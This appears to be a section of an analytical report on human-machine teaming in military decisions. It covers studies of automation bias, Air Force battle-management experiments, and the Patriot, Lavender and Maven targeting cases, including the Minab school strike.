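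The National Academies committee judged that teams of people and AI will not outperform either one working alone unless, among other conditions, the people can understand and predict the AI's behaviour. But people can learn to predict a machine from experience and test results without knowing how it works, so the committee's judgment is a stronger argument for familiarity with the AI than for an explanation of every output.

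The argument for relying on tests and records is that they measure how often a system is wrong, which is what a force most needs to know. A detector that makes one mistake in 10,000 and explains nothing is safer than one that makes one in 20 and gives a fluent reason each time. Explanations take time to read, can mislead people who take them at face value, and may not match the calculation that produced the output. If a force only requires an explanation, a supplier can comply by having a language model write a plausible paragraph beside every recommendation.

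Neither argument works for all four people. The engineer and the investigator need tests and records, and they use explanations mainly to find causes. An explanation has to be faithful to the software, or they will fix the wrong thing. The officer can use a less faithful explanation if it leads her to evidence outside the software, such as the tubes in the picture or a map that shows a farm.

A workable rule would therefore be more specific than NATO's general principle of explainability. For each recommendation to attack, the software should show evidence that the operator can check independently, and the force should test with real operators, under time pressure, whether that display helps them reject bad recommendations. Records should be compulsory, because investigators cannot establish what happened in a particular incident from good test results or a convincing explanation. Guns that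 defend ships against missiles may have to be exempt from the requirement to show checkable evidence, and the case for using them would then depend on how closely the tests matched the attacks they will face.

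## Do human-machine teams decide better than people or machines alone?

Teams of people and AI usually decide better than people alone, but a 2024 review of 106 experiments found that, on average, they do worse than the better of the two partners working alone. The US Air Force has reported that AI tools make its battle managers much faster, but it has not published a comparison of those teams with the tools working alone. A person improves a good machine's decisions only if she corrects more mistakes than she adds, which is difficult.

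### The 2024 meta-analysis

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) statistically combined 370 results from 106 experiments, described in 74 of the 5,126 papers screened. Each experiment had to measure the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers call an improvement over people alone "human augmentation" and use "synergy" only when a team outperforms both people alone and AI alone.

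Hedges' g measures each result as the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. A positive number means the team did better.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better partner, all tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for tasks of deciding | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
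| The same, for tasks of creating | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 means the average team did better than about 74 per cent of people working alone. A g of −0.23 means the average team did better than only about 41 per cent of the results from the stronger partner.

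In decision tasks, participants chose from a fixed set of answers, as the intelligence officer does when she judges whether a vehicle is a launcher or a lorry. In creation tasks, they produced something open-ended, as the river-crossing assistant and its staff officer do when they draft a plan. Teams did significantly better on creation tasks than on decision tasks. But only 34 of the 370 results came from creation tasks, and the average gain in those 34 could be due to chance.

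The relative strength of the person and the AI mattered more. Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments that used the same design for different tasks. Participants spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, and together they were right 69 per cent of the time. With pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the machine.

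An armed force that has decided on legal or moral grounds to keep a person in charge may care most about how teams compare with people alone, and that comparison favors teams. It should still find out how well the machine decides by itself, so that it can tell how much the person's involvement improves or worsens decisions.

The averages are a poor forecast for any particular military system. Results varied enormously between experiments, and the participants included doctors, students and people doing small paid jobs online. The sample also leaves out tasks that neither partner could do alone. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so they are only a baseline for the models of 2025 and 2026. Stronger models will beat people at more tasks, and teams fell furthest short of the machine alone on tasks where the machine beat people. If this pattern holds, better AI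 will make mixed teams more accurate but also make it harder to justify including a person on grounds of accuracy.

In more than 95 per cent of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues studied, the AI gave advice and a person made the final choice. They suggest giving each partner the parts of a task it does best. Only three of the experiments divided the work that way in advance. The average effect in those three was slightly positive, at 0.22, but far too uncertain to rely on.

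### When a person adds accuracy

Simple arithmetic shows how a careful person can make a good machine worse. Let m be the machine's accuracy, c the share of its correct advice that the person overrides, and w the share of its wrong advice that she successfully corrects. Then:

team accuracy = m(1 − c) + (1 − m)w

Suppose the brigade's detector sorts 1,000 vehicles into launchers and lorries and gets 900 right, so its accuracy (m) is 0.90. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The officer reviews every answer. She wrongly overrides 5 per cent of the correct answers (c = 0.05), which loses 45, and corrects 30 per cent of the 100 wrong ones (w = 0.30), which gains 30. The team gets 885 right, an accuracy of 0.885, while the detector alone would have got 15 more right.

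She would have to correct more than 45 of the 100 mistakes to improve accuracy, so w must exceed 0.45. In general, w must exceed mc ÷ (1 − m). Because this detector gives nine correct answers for every wrong one, overriding one more percentage point of its good advice cancels out the gain from correcting nine points of its bad advice.

The next table keeps her habits the same and changes the detector.

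| Detector alone | Team | Share of mistakes she must correct to add accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75.5% | More than 12% |
| 90% | 88.5% | More than 45% |
| 99% | 94.4% | More than 100%, which is impossible |

The best detector gets 990 answers right and ten wrong. The reviewer wrongly overrides about 50 of the correct answers, so she would do harm even if she caught all ten mistakes. If she still caught only three of the ten, she would have to override fewer than three correct answers to improve the result.

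By the same formula, participants in the bird experiment must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's mistakes to raise accuracy from the AI's 73 per cent to 90 per cent. In the hotel review experiment, where accuracy fell from 73 to 69 per cent, they must have overridden at least 5 per cent of the AI's correct answers.

In practice, c and w depend on the machine. A person who has seen a detector succeed 500 times in a row may stop looking closely, so w could fall as the remaining mistakes become rarer and stranger.

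Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, although some mistakes matter more than others. Suppose half of the 1,000 vehicles are launchers and half are lorries, and that the detector alone makes 50 mistakes of each kind. The officer is cautious about harming civilians. The 30 mistakes she corrects are all lorries that the detector had called launchers, and the 45 correct answers she overrules are all launchers that she lets go.

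| | Lorries called launchers | Launchers missed | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Detector and cautious officer | 20 | 95 | 115 |

The team puts 30 fewer civilian vehicles at risk but misses 45 more launchers, so it makes more mistakes overall. It is the better choice for anyone who thinks that attacking a civilian lorry is more than one and a half times as bad as missing a launcher (45 ÷ 30). An officer who was eager to attack could produce the same overall score of 88.5 per cent with the two kinds of mistake reversed, and readers could not see the difference from the score alone.

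A detector's accuracy score covers only the question the detector answers. Correctly classifying the vehicle in the orchard does not protect the family in the farmhouse beside it. A machine also tends to repeat its mistakes. If irrigation pipes confuse the detector at one farm, they will probably confuse it at the next, whereas ten tired officers are less likely to all make the same mistake.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

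The closest thing to a military test of these questions is a series of US Air Force experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), which began in Las Vegas in April 2025. The participants are air battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft and match them to targets. Each sprint focuses on one decision they make. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*, the battle managers first run through a simulated battle with their usual tools while software developers watch. The developers then spend two weeks writing AI tools for that decision, and the battle managers try them in similar scenarios.

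| Experiment | Decision | Without the new tools | With the new tools, or by the tools | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Which actions are possible, allowed and desirable | Baseline | Decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid solutions | Machine errors about as common as human ones |
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Which weapon to use on a target | About 16 minutes for three options | About 8 seconds for ten options | On par with people, but some options unworkable |
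| DASH 3, September 2025 | Which sequence of actions to take | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans viable | Under a minute | 97% of plans viable for the best tools |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three kinds of task in one workflow | 50 to 60 minutes per task, by one officer's estimate | Five or six tasks in the same time | Analysis unfinished |

The DASH 1 figures come from Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the team behind the experiment and is quoted in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025). The DASH 3 figures come from his successor, Colonel John Ohlund, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026). Deb Henley works in public affairs for the wing that hosts the experiments, so these are the organisers' summaries of their own work. They omit the number of battle managers, the spread of their scores and how the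 judges decided that a plan was viable.

The gains in speed are too large to be chance, but practice may explain part of them, because the battle managers did the baseline first and used the tools later. A fairer test would have half of them start with the tools. The developers had also watched the baseline and built their software for scenarios much like the ones in the final test.

Generating more options does not necessarily lead to better decisions. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that two companies in DASH 2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to read the options for a single problem. She will therefore look at the few that the software ranks highest, which makes the ranking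 part of the decision.

Some of the options were also bad. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team, said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, he said, the software proposed using a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosted the event, told DefenseScoop that some tools had erred because the Air Force had not given them weather data, and that a person would consider the weather without prompting. The U.S. Department of War reports that in one case, changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent.

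An officer who knows that it is overcast can correct a class of mistakes that software without weather data cannot detect, which gives her a high w for those cases. The advantage lasts only until engineers connect the weather data. In DASH 3, they had still not fully done so, and staff introduced airfield closures and delays by hand.

### People with AI against AI alone

In DASH, the Air Force compared people using the tools with people working without them, and also scored the tools' output. Its published accounts do not compare the teams' final decisions with those the tools would have made alone. They can therefore support a claim of augmentation, meaning that teams decide better than people alone, but not of synergy, meaning that teams decide better than either people or tools alone.

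If 97 per cent of the best tools' plans in DASH 3 were viable and only 48 per cent of the human ones were, the AI was much the stronger partner. (Ohlund compared the best software with typical human performance, which favours the software.) In the meta-analysis, adding a person to a stronger AI usually made the results worse. But drafting a battle plan is a creative task, and teams did best at tasks of that kind. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, described some of the tools' plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her crew a starting point. Her changes may have improved adequate plans or spoiled some that were already sound.

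The Air Force could cheaply test whether the crew's choice improves on the software's by having judges score the plan that the software ranked first and the plan that the crew chose, without knowing which was which. The judges would need a finer scale than "viable", because a viable plan can still be a poor one.

In May 2026, the Air Force ran a more ambitious version of the experiments, called MASH, in which one company's tool identified objects, another's matched them with weapons or other capabilities, and a third's drew up courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between the tools. Ohlund said early results showed gains in speed similar to the previous ones. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team could do five or six tasks in the time one had taken.

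Linking tools creates a risk that separate tests of each tool do not reveal. If each of three tools were right 90 per cent of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would be right only about 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A crew that checks only the final plan might not notice that the first tool had misidentified the target.

Another sprint followed in July. In the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026), Elizabeth Frost of the research laboratory said that a well-designed team can free up an operator's mental resources. Henley's article gives no figures for speed or the quality of plans. Ohlund wants future experiments to pose ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, which would make them more like war but much harder to score.

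### Savings in staff work

Some of the strongest claims for military AI are that it reduces the number of people a task needs. With the Maven Smart System, the decision-support system that grew out of Project Maven, 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work in 2022 that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites this comparison but adds that the corps' first trial of the system, in 2020, "did not go especially well".

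A hundredfold reduction in staff is impressive even if the comparison is rough. Communications, sensors and weapons all improved in the 19 years between the two teams, so AI cannot account for the whole reduction. The figures also measure only labour, so they do not show whether the 20 people chose targets more accurately than the 2,000, or how many mistakes a larger staff would have caught.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think similar savings are possible in supplying ammunition to artillery units and in planning air operations, which now takes 72 hours for each day's flights. The tools they propose do not exist yet, so the gains are projections. They expect the main obstacle to be data, much of which is in slides and spreadsheets that individual units keep in their own formats. The same problem would affect the planning assistant at the river crossing if each battalion recorded its fuel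 differently.

RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), sponsored by US Army Futures Command, aimed to identify obstacles to pairing soldiers with AI and recommend ways around them. The study points out that soldiers in the best small units can recognise one another in the dark by outline and gait, and that the best staffs learn their commander's style over time. A two-week sprint cannot show how a mixed team will perform after a year, because by then an officer may have learned where her software fails or may have stopped checking it.

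### Automation bias and calibrated trust

Automation bias takes two forms. An officer commits an error of commission if she approves an attack on a lorry because the detector labelled it a launcher. She commits an error of omission if she never looks for a farmhouse because the software raised no alert. The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, in which a person rejects a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. The War Zone mentions a DARPA test in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

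In the formula, automation bias lowers w and algorithm aversion raises c. Calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the system's reliability in each situation, keeps w high and c low.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people's knowledge of AI affects their reliance on it. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented all adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers.

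In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds and could not see the whole aircraft. In most of these rounds, they could change their answer after receiving advice from either a "human analyst" or an "AI algorithm". The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and made its advice right or wrong at random.

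Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. In their view, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot are more selective.

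The curve fits that account but does not establish it, because changing an answer is not always a mistake. The average participant got 2.65 out of 5 right in the practice rounds, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice from a system they have been told is well tested. The expert end of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

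Participants changed their answers more often in the harder rounds and less often if they had done well in practice. Telling them that the algorithm had been extensively tested made a difference of only about 1.7 percentage points, which is worrying for any force that hopes to calibrate trust by publishing test results.

### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with the 702 members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The comparison covers the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice.

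| | Cadets | Comparable civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed the AI's wrong advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted chance of following the AI when its advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Kept a different answer or failed to switch when the AI was right, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to follow bad advice. The predicted probabilities adjust for age, sex, knowledge of AI, trust in AI and skill in the practice rounds, so the cadets' greater skill at identifying aircraft does not seem to explain the whole gap.

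Kahn and colleagues label the last row algorithm aversion and conclude that it was much more common than automation bias in both groups. The label is doubtful because their total of 516 rounds with AI advice seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Four of the nine versions of a round included AI advice, so 236 cadets with five easier rounds each should have produced about 524 such rounds, close to the number counted. A cadet who keeps a correct answer after the AI confirms it has not rejected the AI's advice, so the true rate of aversion is probably well below 44 per cent, and it may differ between the groups.

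The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when they were told that the adviser was well tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they were told that it was still in testing. The civilians changed theirs about equally often under both descriptions (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). Calibrated trust requires adjusting to evidence of reliability, although here the description did not indicate whether the advice was right.

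Kahn and colleagues think that military education, including West Point's courses on AI, may explain the cadets' performance, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. People were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the two groups differed in other ways. The cadets all attended an American academy and answered in 2025, while the civilians came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were also more likely to be studying science or engineering. They knew more about AI, but that knowledge did not predict who would resist bad advice once the researchers allowed for the other differences. Something else, such as practice in making decisions under pressure, may have protected the cadets.

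Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Their subjects were cadets, who are still students, so they call for similar experiments with non-commissioned officers, members of other services, and mid- and late-career officers, who may be more or less prone to the bias than cadets. The battle managers in the DASH experiments were already serving, but the Air Force has not reported how often they accepted a bad plan or discarded a good one.

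### Remedies for over-reliance

Training is the remedy that armed forces mention most. The West Point results are encouraging, but no one has yet shown that a particular course caused them. Some training could even be harmful, as the nine-country results suggest, because people with a little background in AI relied on it more than people with none. A one-hour introduction that mainly demonstrates what the software can do could bring soldiers to the level of knowledge at which people rely on AI most. Lessons on where a specific system fails are more likely to help, because an officer can apply them to a particular judgment, such as identifying a vehicle on her screen.

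Showing people the AI's confidence is popular, but it made no significant difference to how well teams performed across the experiments in the meta-analysis, and neither did explanations. Particular designs can still work despite that average, as the short, checkable reasons in the convoy experiment did. A percentage beside every detection gives the officer nothing to check. A warning that appears only when the system is outside the conditions its developers tested would be easier to act on.

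Forcing people to judge independently means making them record their own answer before they see the machine's. Both aircraft experiments did this, but neither had a group that saw the advice first, so they cannot show whether answering first helped. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the machine's output and verify it themselves.

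A person's independent answer is useful even when the person is less accurate than the machine. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the detector is right 90 per cent of the time and the officer 80 per cent, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 74 per cent of vehicles and be right about 97 per cent of those. On the other 26 per cent, the detector will be right more often than the officer, so letting her overrule it would lower accuracy. But the team can use the disagreements to choose which vehicles to check again. If another drone or a nearby unit could settle those cases correctly nine times out of ten, the team would be right about 95 per cent of the time, more often than either the detector or the officer alone.

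This only works if the two judgments are separate. An officer who has already seen a red box around the vehicle can no longer judge it independently. The method also takes time, which the Air Force's experiments were meant to save. It suits a choice between attacking and waiting better than a choice among 300 weapon options, and it may make people cling to their first answer, which would raise c.

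Training that includes machine failures is meant to help soldiers catch the errors of a system that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Soldiers who train only with software that works may never learn what its mistakes look like. Instructors could test them by feeding the software a lorry carrying pipes, a false report about a bridge or a target under cloud, and seeing who notices the errors. The review supports the case for such exercises, but it does not show that the habit of checking lasts once soldiers return to a system that rarely fails.

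Too many planted mistakes could also teach soldiers to distrust good advice. In the example of the 1,000 vehicles, suppose that training raised the share of mistakes the officer corrects from 30 to 50 per cent, but also raised the share of good advice she overrides from 5 to 6 per cent. The team's accuracy would rise from 88.5 to 89.6 per cent, still below that of the detector alone. Instructors should therefore mix planted mistakes with cases in which the software is surprising but right, and record both shares for each crew. With these figures, a force could tell whether its people were improving the machine's decisions and which kind of mistake they needed training to avoid.

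## What has the use of AI and automation in war shown?

War has shown that people can approve an attack without being able to tell that it is a mistake. In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft that the system had classified as missiles. Israeli intelligence officers have alleged that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a person whom software had marked as a target in Gaza. The Israeli military disputes this. In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces used AI to help strike more than 1,000 targets in a day. One was a school that an outdated record listed as a military site. The evidence is strongest for the Patriot cases and weakest for Gaza.

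### Patriot missiles in 2003

Patriot is an air defence system that shoots down aircraft and incoming missiles. Its radar tracks an object, and its software classifies the object by features such as speed, height and course. The crew can decide whether to fire, or they can set the system to fire automatically. The system also sends a coded radio signal, called identification friend or foe (IFF), which friendly aircraft should answer.

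On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft did not answer the identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. The Patriot crew thought a missile was heading for them, had about a minute to decide, and fired, killing both of the Tornado's airmen.

Britain's board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, identified several causes. Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered many types found around the world, when they should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq had. The Tornado's IFF equipment had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery had limited contact with other units. The battery's crew had trained to recognise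 generic threats but not false alarms.

On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre writes that the system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers made ready but gave no order to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. Unlike the first crew, which had approved an attack on a wrongly classified aircraft, this crew had in effect approved an attack without realising it.

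The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's record in *Patriot System Performance* (2005). It judged that the system had done well in its nine engagements with Iraqi ballistic missiles. Counting the two friendly aircraft it also engaged, however, 2 of its 11 engagements (about 18 per cent) were against its own side. The board found that Patriot was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in 2003 there were few enemy missiles and a great many friendly aircraft.

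The board also pointed out that very rare errors become likely when a system has enough chances to make them. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and there were up to 60 Patriot units. If every unit had observed every sortie once, they would have made 2.46 million observations. A system that misclassified a friendly aircraft once in a million observations would still have made two or three mistakes.

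John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the incidents for years, concluded in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Army had automated the crew's work without considering what would be left for people to do. Operators had to watch a screen for hours, then recognise within seconds that a usually reliable machine was wrong. Their training was largely routine drills, which did not prepare them for that. Hawley also writes that tests had revealed misclassification problems well before the war.

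This evidence is strong because official investigators in two countries could question those involved and examine the equipment, and Hawley had years to study the causes. But it concerns software that followed rules engineers wrote, so it is better evidence of how people supervise automation than of how modern AI fails.

### AI-supported targeting in Gaza

Israel has used software to suggest targets faster than analysts could find them by hand. One system, the Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of Israel's general staff, said in 2023 that analysts had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a new machine had produced 100 in a day during the 2021 war.

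The most serious allegations concern another system, Lavender. *'Lavender'* (2024), Yuval Abraham's article for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, is based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system scored residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

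According to these officers, the military checked a sample of Lavender's results early in the war, found them about 90 per cent accurate, and approved their wide use. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure the person was a man. The officers also said that commanders allowed attacks on low-ranking militants even if 15 or 20 civilians were expected to die.

A check that short could catch only the mistake of marking a woman, because the armed groups did not recruit women as fighters. Confirming the target's sex would not have helped if Lavender had marked a male police officer or a man with the same name as a militant. At an error rate of 10 per cent, Lavender would have wrongly marked 3,700 of 37,000 people, although it is not known how many of the 37,000 Israel attacked.

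The Israeli military replied that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database that analysts use to compare intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack. Analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would comply with international law and the military's own rules.

Both accounts describe software that brings together information about people, and in both a person reviews the result before an attack. They differ on whether the software rated people as likely militants and whether the review was more than a formality. *The Guardian* later reported on a 2023 talk in which an Israeli intelligence official described using machine learning to find Hamas members based on the characteristics of known members. This supports the officers' account of the ratings, but the talk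 concerned an earlier operation and does not show how officers used Lavender after October 2023.

Similar accounts from six officers are better evidence than one account, but readers cannot check who the officers were, how many units they worked in or how typical their experience was. In its reply, the military described what its rules require, but officers may not have followed those rules under pressure. The allegation of 20-second reviews is therefore credible but unproven. Logs of how long each analyst spent on a target, and how often analysts rejected one, would do much to settle the dispute.

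### Maven in the Iran war

The United States began its war with Iran, Operation Epic Fury, on 28 February 2026. By then, American forces were using the Maven Smart System in every regional command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Maven, made by Palantir, combines more than 150 data feeds into one picture that staff can use to choose, rank and coordinate targets.

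The most detailed public account is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It reports that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the attack on Iran. Staff once needed hours to list proposed targets and assess how they fitted an operation's aims. Before the attack, the Maven system reduced much of that work to several minutes. Analysts supplied the system's information, and further stages of review followed before anyone launched a weapon.

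War on the Rocks reports that Maven also ran a language model, Anthropic's Claude, which helped generate and prioritise targets. NDTV confirms that the Pentagon used Anthropic's tools in operations against Iran, even though the two had fallen out over the company's limits on military use. These accounts do not show which tasks Claude did for a particular target. Helping to generate and prioritise targets could mean summarising ten reports about a naval base or ranking the base above fifty other targets, which are very different roles.

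The Pentagon presents the war as proof that Maven works. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee in May that Maven and a related data platform had enabled American forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets". He said they had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region from weeks to hours. Maven had more than 50,000 users, from units in the field to the president.

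These numbers measure activity and speed. Stanley did not say how many of the 13,000 targets were the right ones, or which part of the process now takes seconds. That matters because it would be harmless to look up a target's coordinates in seconds, but not to decide that quickly whether families live there. Stanley runs the office responsible for Maven and was asking Congress to support its expansion, so he had reason to choose favourable figures. He did not mention the Minab school in his written statement.

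The official position is that people made the final decisions. The Pentagon official who answered Bloomberg's questions about the new targeting doctrine added that AI lets commanders act on the "most current and accurate operational picture possible". Vice President J.D. Vance said in May that military personnel must keep the final say, according to Defense Daily's *Military Personnel Must Retain Targeting Decision Go Or No Go, Vance Says*, but his view of how AI should be used doesn't show how it was used. No public evidence contradicts the claim that people approved the strikes, but the claim doesn't cover how much time they had or what they knew.

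### How volume limits review

The average time available to review each target depends on three numbers:

minutes per target = reviewers × minutes available ÷ targets

If ten people reviewed 1,000 targets over 24 hours without a break, each target would get 14.4 minutes (10 × 1,440 minutes ÷ 1,000). The number of reviewers is an assumption. In practice, keeping ten reviewers working for 24 hours would take about 30 people in eight-hour shifts.

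| Assumed reviewers at work for 24 hours | Targets | Average time for each target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.4 minutes |
| 10 | 1,000 | 14.4 minutes |
| 42 | 1,000 | About an hour |
| 10 | 50 | 4.8 hours |

If an analyst, a lawyer and a specialist in civilian harm must each examine every target, the ten people have 4.8 minutes for each examination instead of 14.4. In that time someone could read a summary and look at an image, but could hardly trace the summary back to its sources.

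The real reviewers may have had longer, because staff can examine fixed sites before a war starts. If the same ten people had spread the work over two weeks, they would have had more than three hours for each target, which is a strong reason to review fixed targets in advance. But the Los Angeles Times reported that the administration's demand for an overwhelming first attack shortened the time for finalising targets.

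Software could give people more time, as the last row of the table suggests. If it reliably picked out the 50 targets with the oldest or most contradictory records, the same ten people could spend almost five hours on each. They would have to add more reviewers or accept that the other 950 targets got little attention. They would also need the authority to hold back a doubtful target while the rest of the attack went ahead.

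### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and its grounds in Minab, southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times reported more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died.

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike on an Iranian school. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, as Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) reports. In October, advisers to Hegseth planned to hold the report back until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past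 November midterms*. Officials told Bloomberg that the investigators had nearly finished months earlier. The publicly known findings therefore come from unnamed officials.

Satellite imagery is the best evidence that anyone can check. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, 2026) reports that in 2013 the school and a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard were part of the same compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. An image from December 2025 showed dozens of people in the courtyard, apparently playing. Sources briefed on the preliminary findings told the reporters that Centcom had created the target coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

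Later reports describe several missed chances to correct the record. Two of these reports, SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* and Aydogan's (2026) *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, summarise a July CNN investigation.

| Chance to catch the mistake | What reportedly happened | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
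| Update old records | Analysts gave priority to mobile and more threatening targets, so many fixed sites went unchecked | Aydogan |
| Pass on new information | An analyst noticed changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system with no link to the main targeting database | Los Angeles Times |
| Act on warnings | The targeting system marked some Iranian records as out of date, and senior commanders approved strikes anyway | SAN |
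| Question the list | Some Centcom staff expected Maven to point out old or inconsistent information | Los Angeles Times |
| Review the danger to civilians | Nobody from the civilian harm team examined the site | Los Angeles Times |

Hegseth had cut Centcom's civilian harm team from ten people to one. Working around the clock, that person would have had less than a minute and a half for each of the first day's 1,000 targets. Officials also told Bloomberg that planners had chosen not to involve the team. It is unclear whether a review would have saved the school, but such teams' work includes mapping the civilians around a target.

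The label that wrongly identified the school as a base came from an old intelligence record, and the evidence does not show that AI made the mistake. Staff fed the record into Maven with other possible targets, and the site came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. It is not publicly known whether Claude processed the record.

Officials involved in the investigation said some Centcom personnel relied too much on Maven, and listed this among the causes along with old intelligence, haste and staff cuts. If so, those personnel made an error of omission, one of the two forms of automation bias. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. The officials and Palantir could both be right, since people can rely on a program for a check it was not built to make.

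CNN's account and Bloomberg's point to different remedies. A clear alert on the screen might have saved the school if the staff wrongly expected Maven to warn them about old records, but another alert might have made no difference if commanders saw warnings and set them aside to save time. Both could have happened, because different people handled the target at different stages. Since the strike, Palantir has added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies. The feature addresses the problem of missing warnings, but not that of commanders setting warnings aside.

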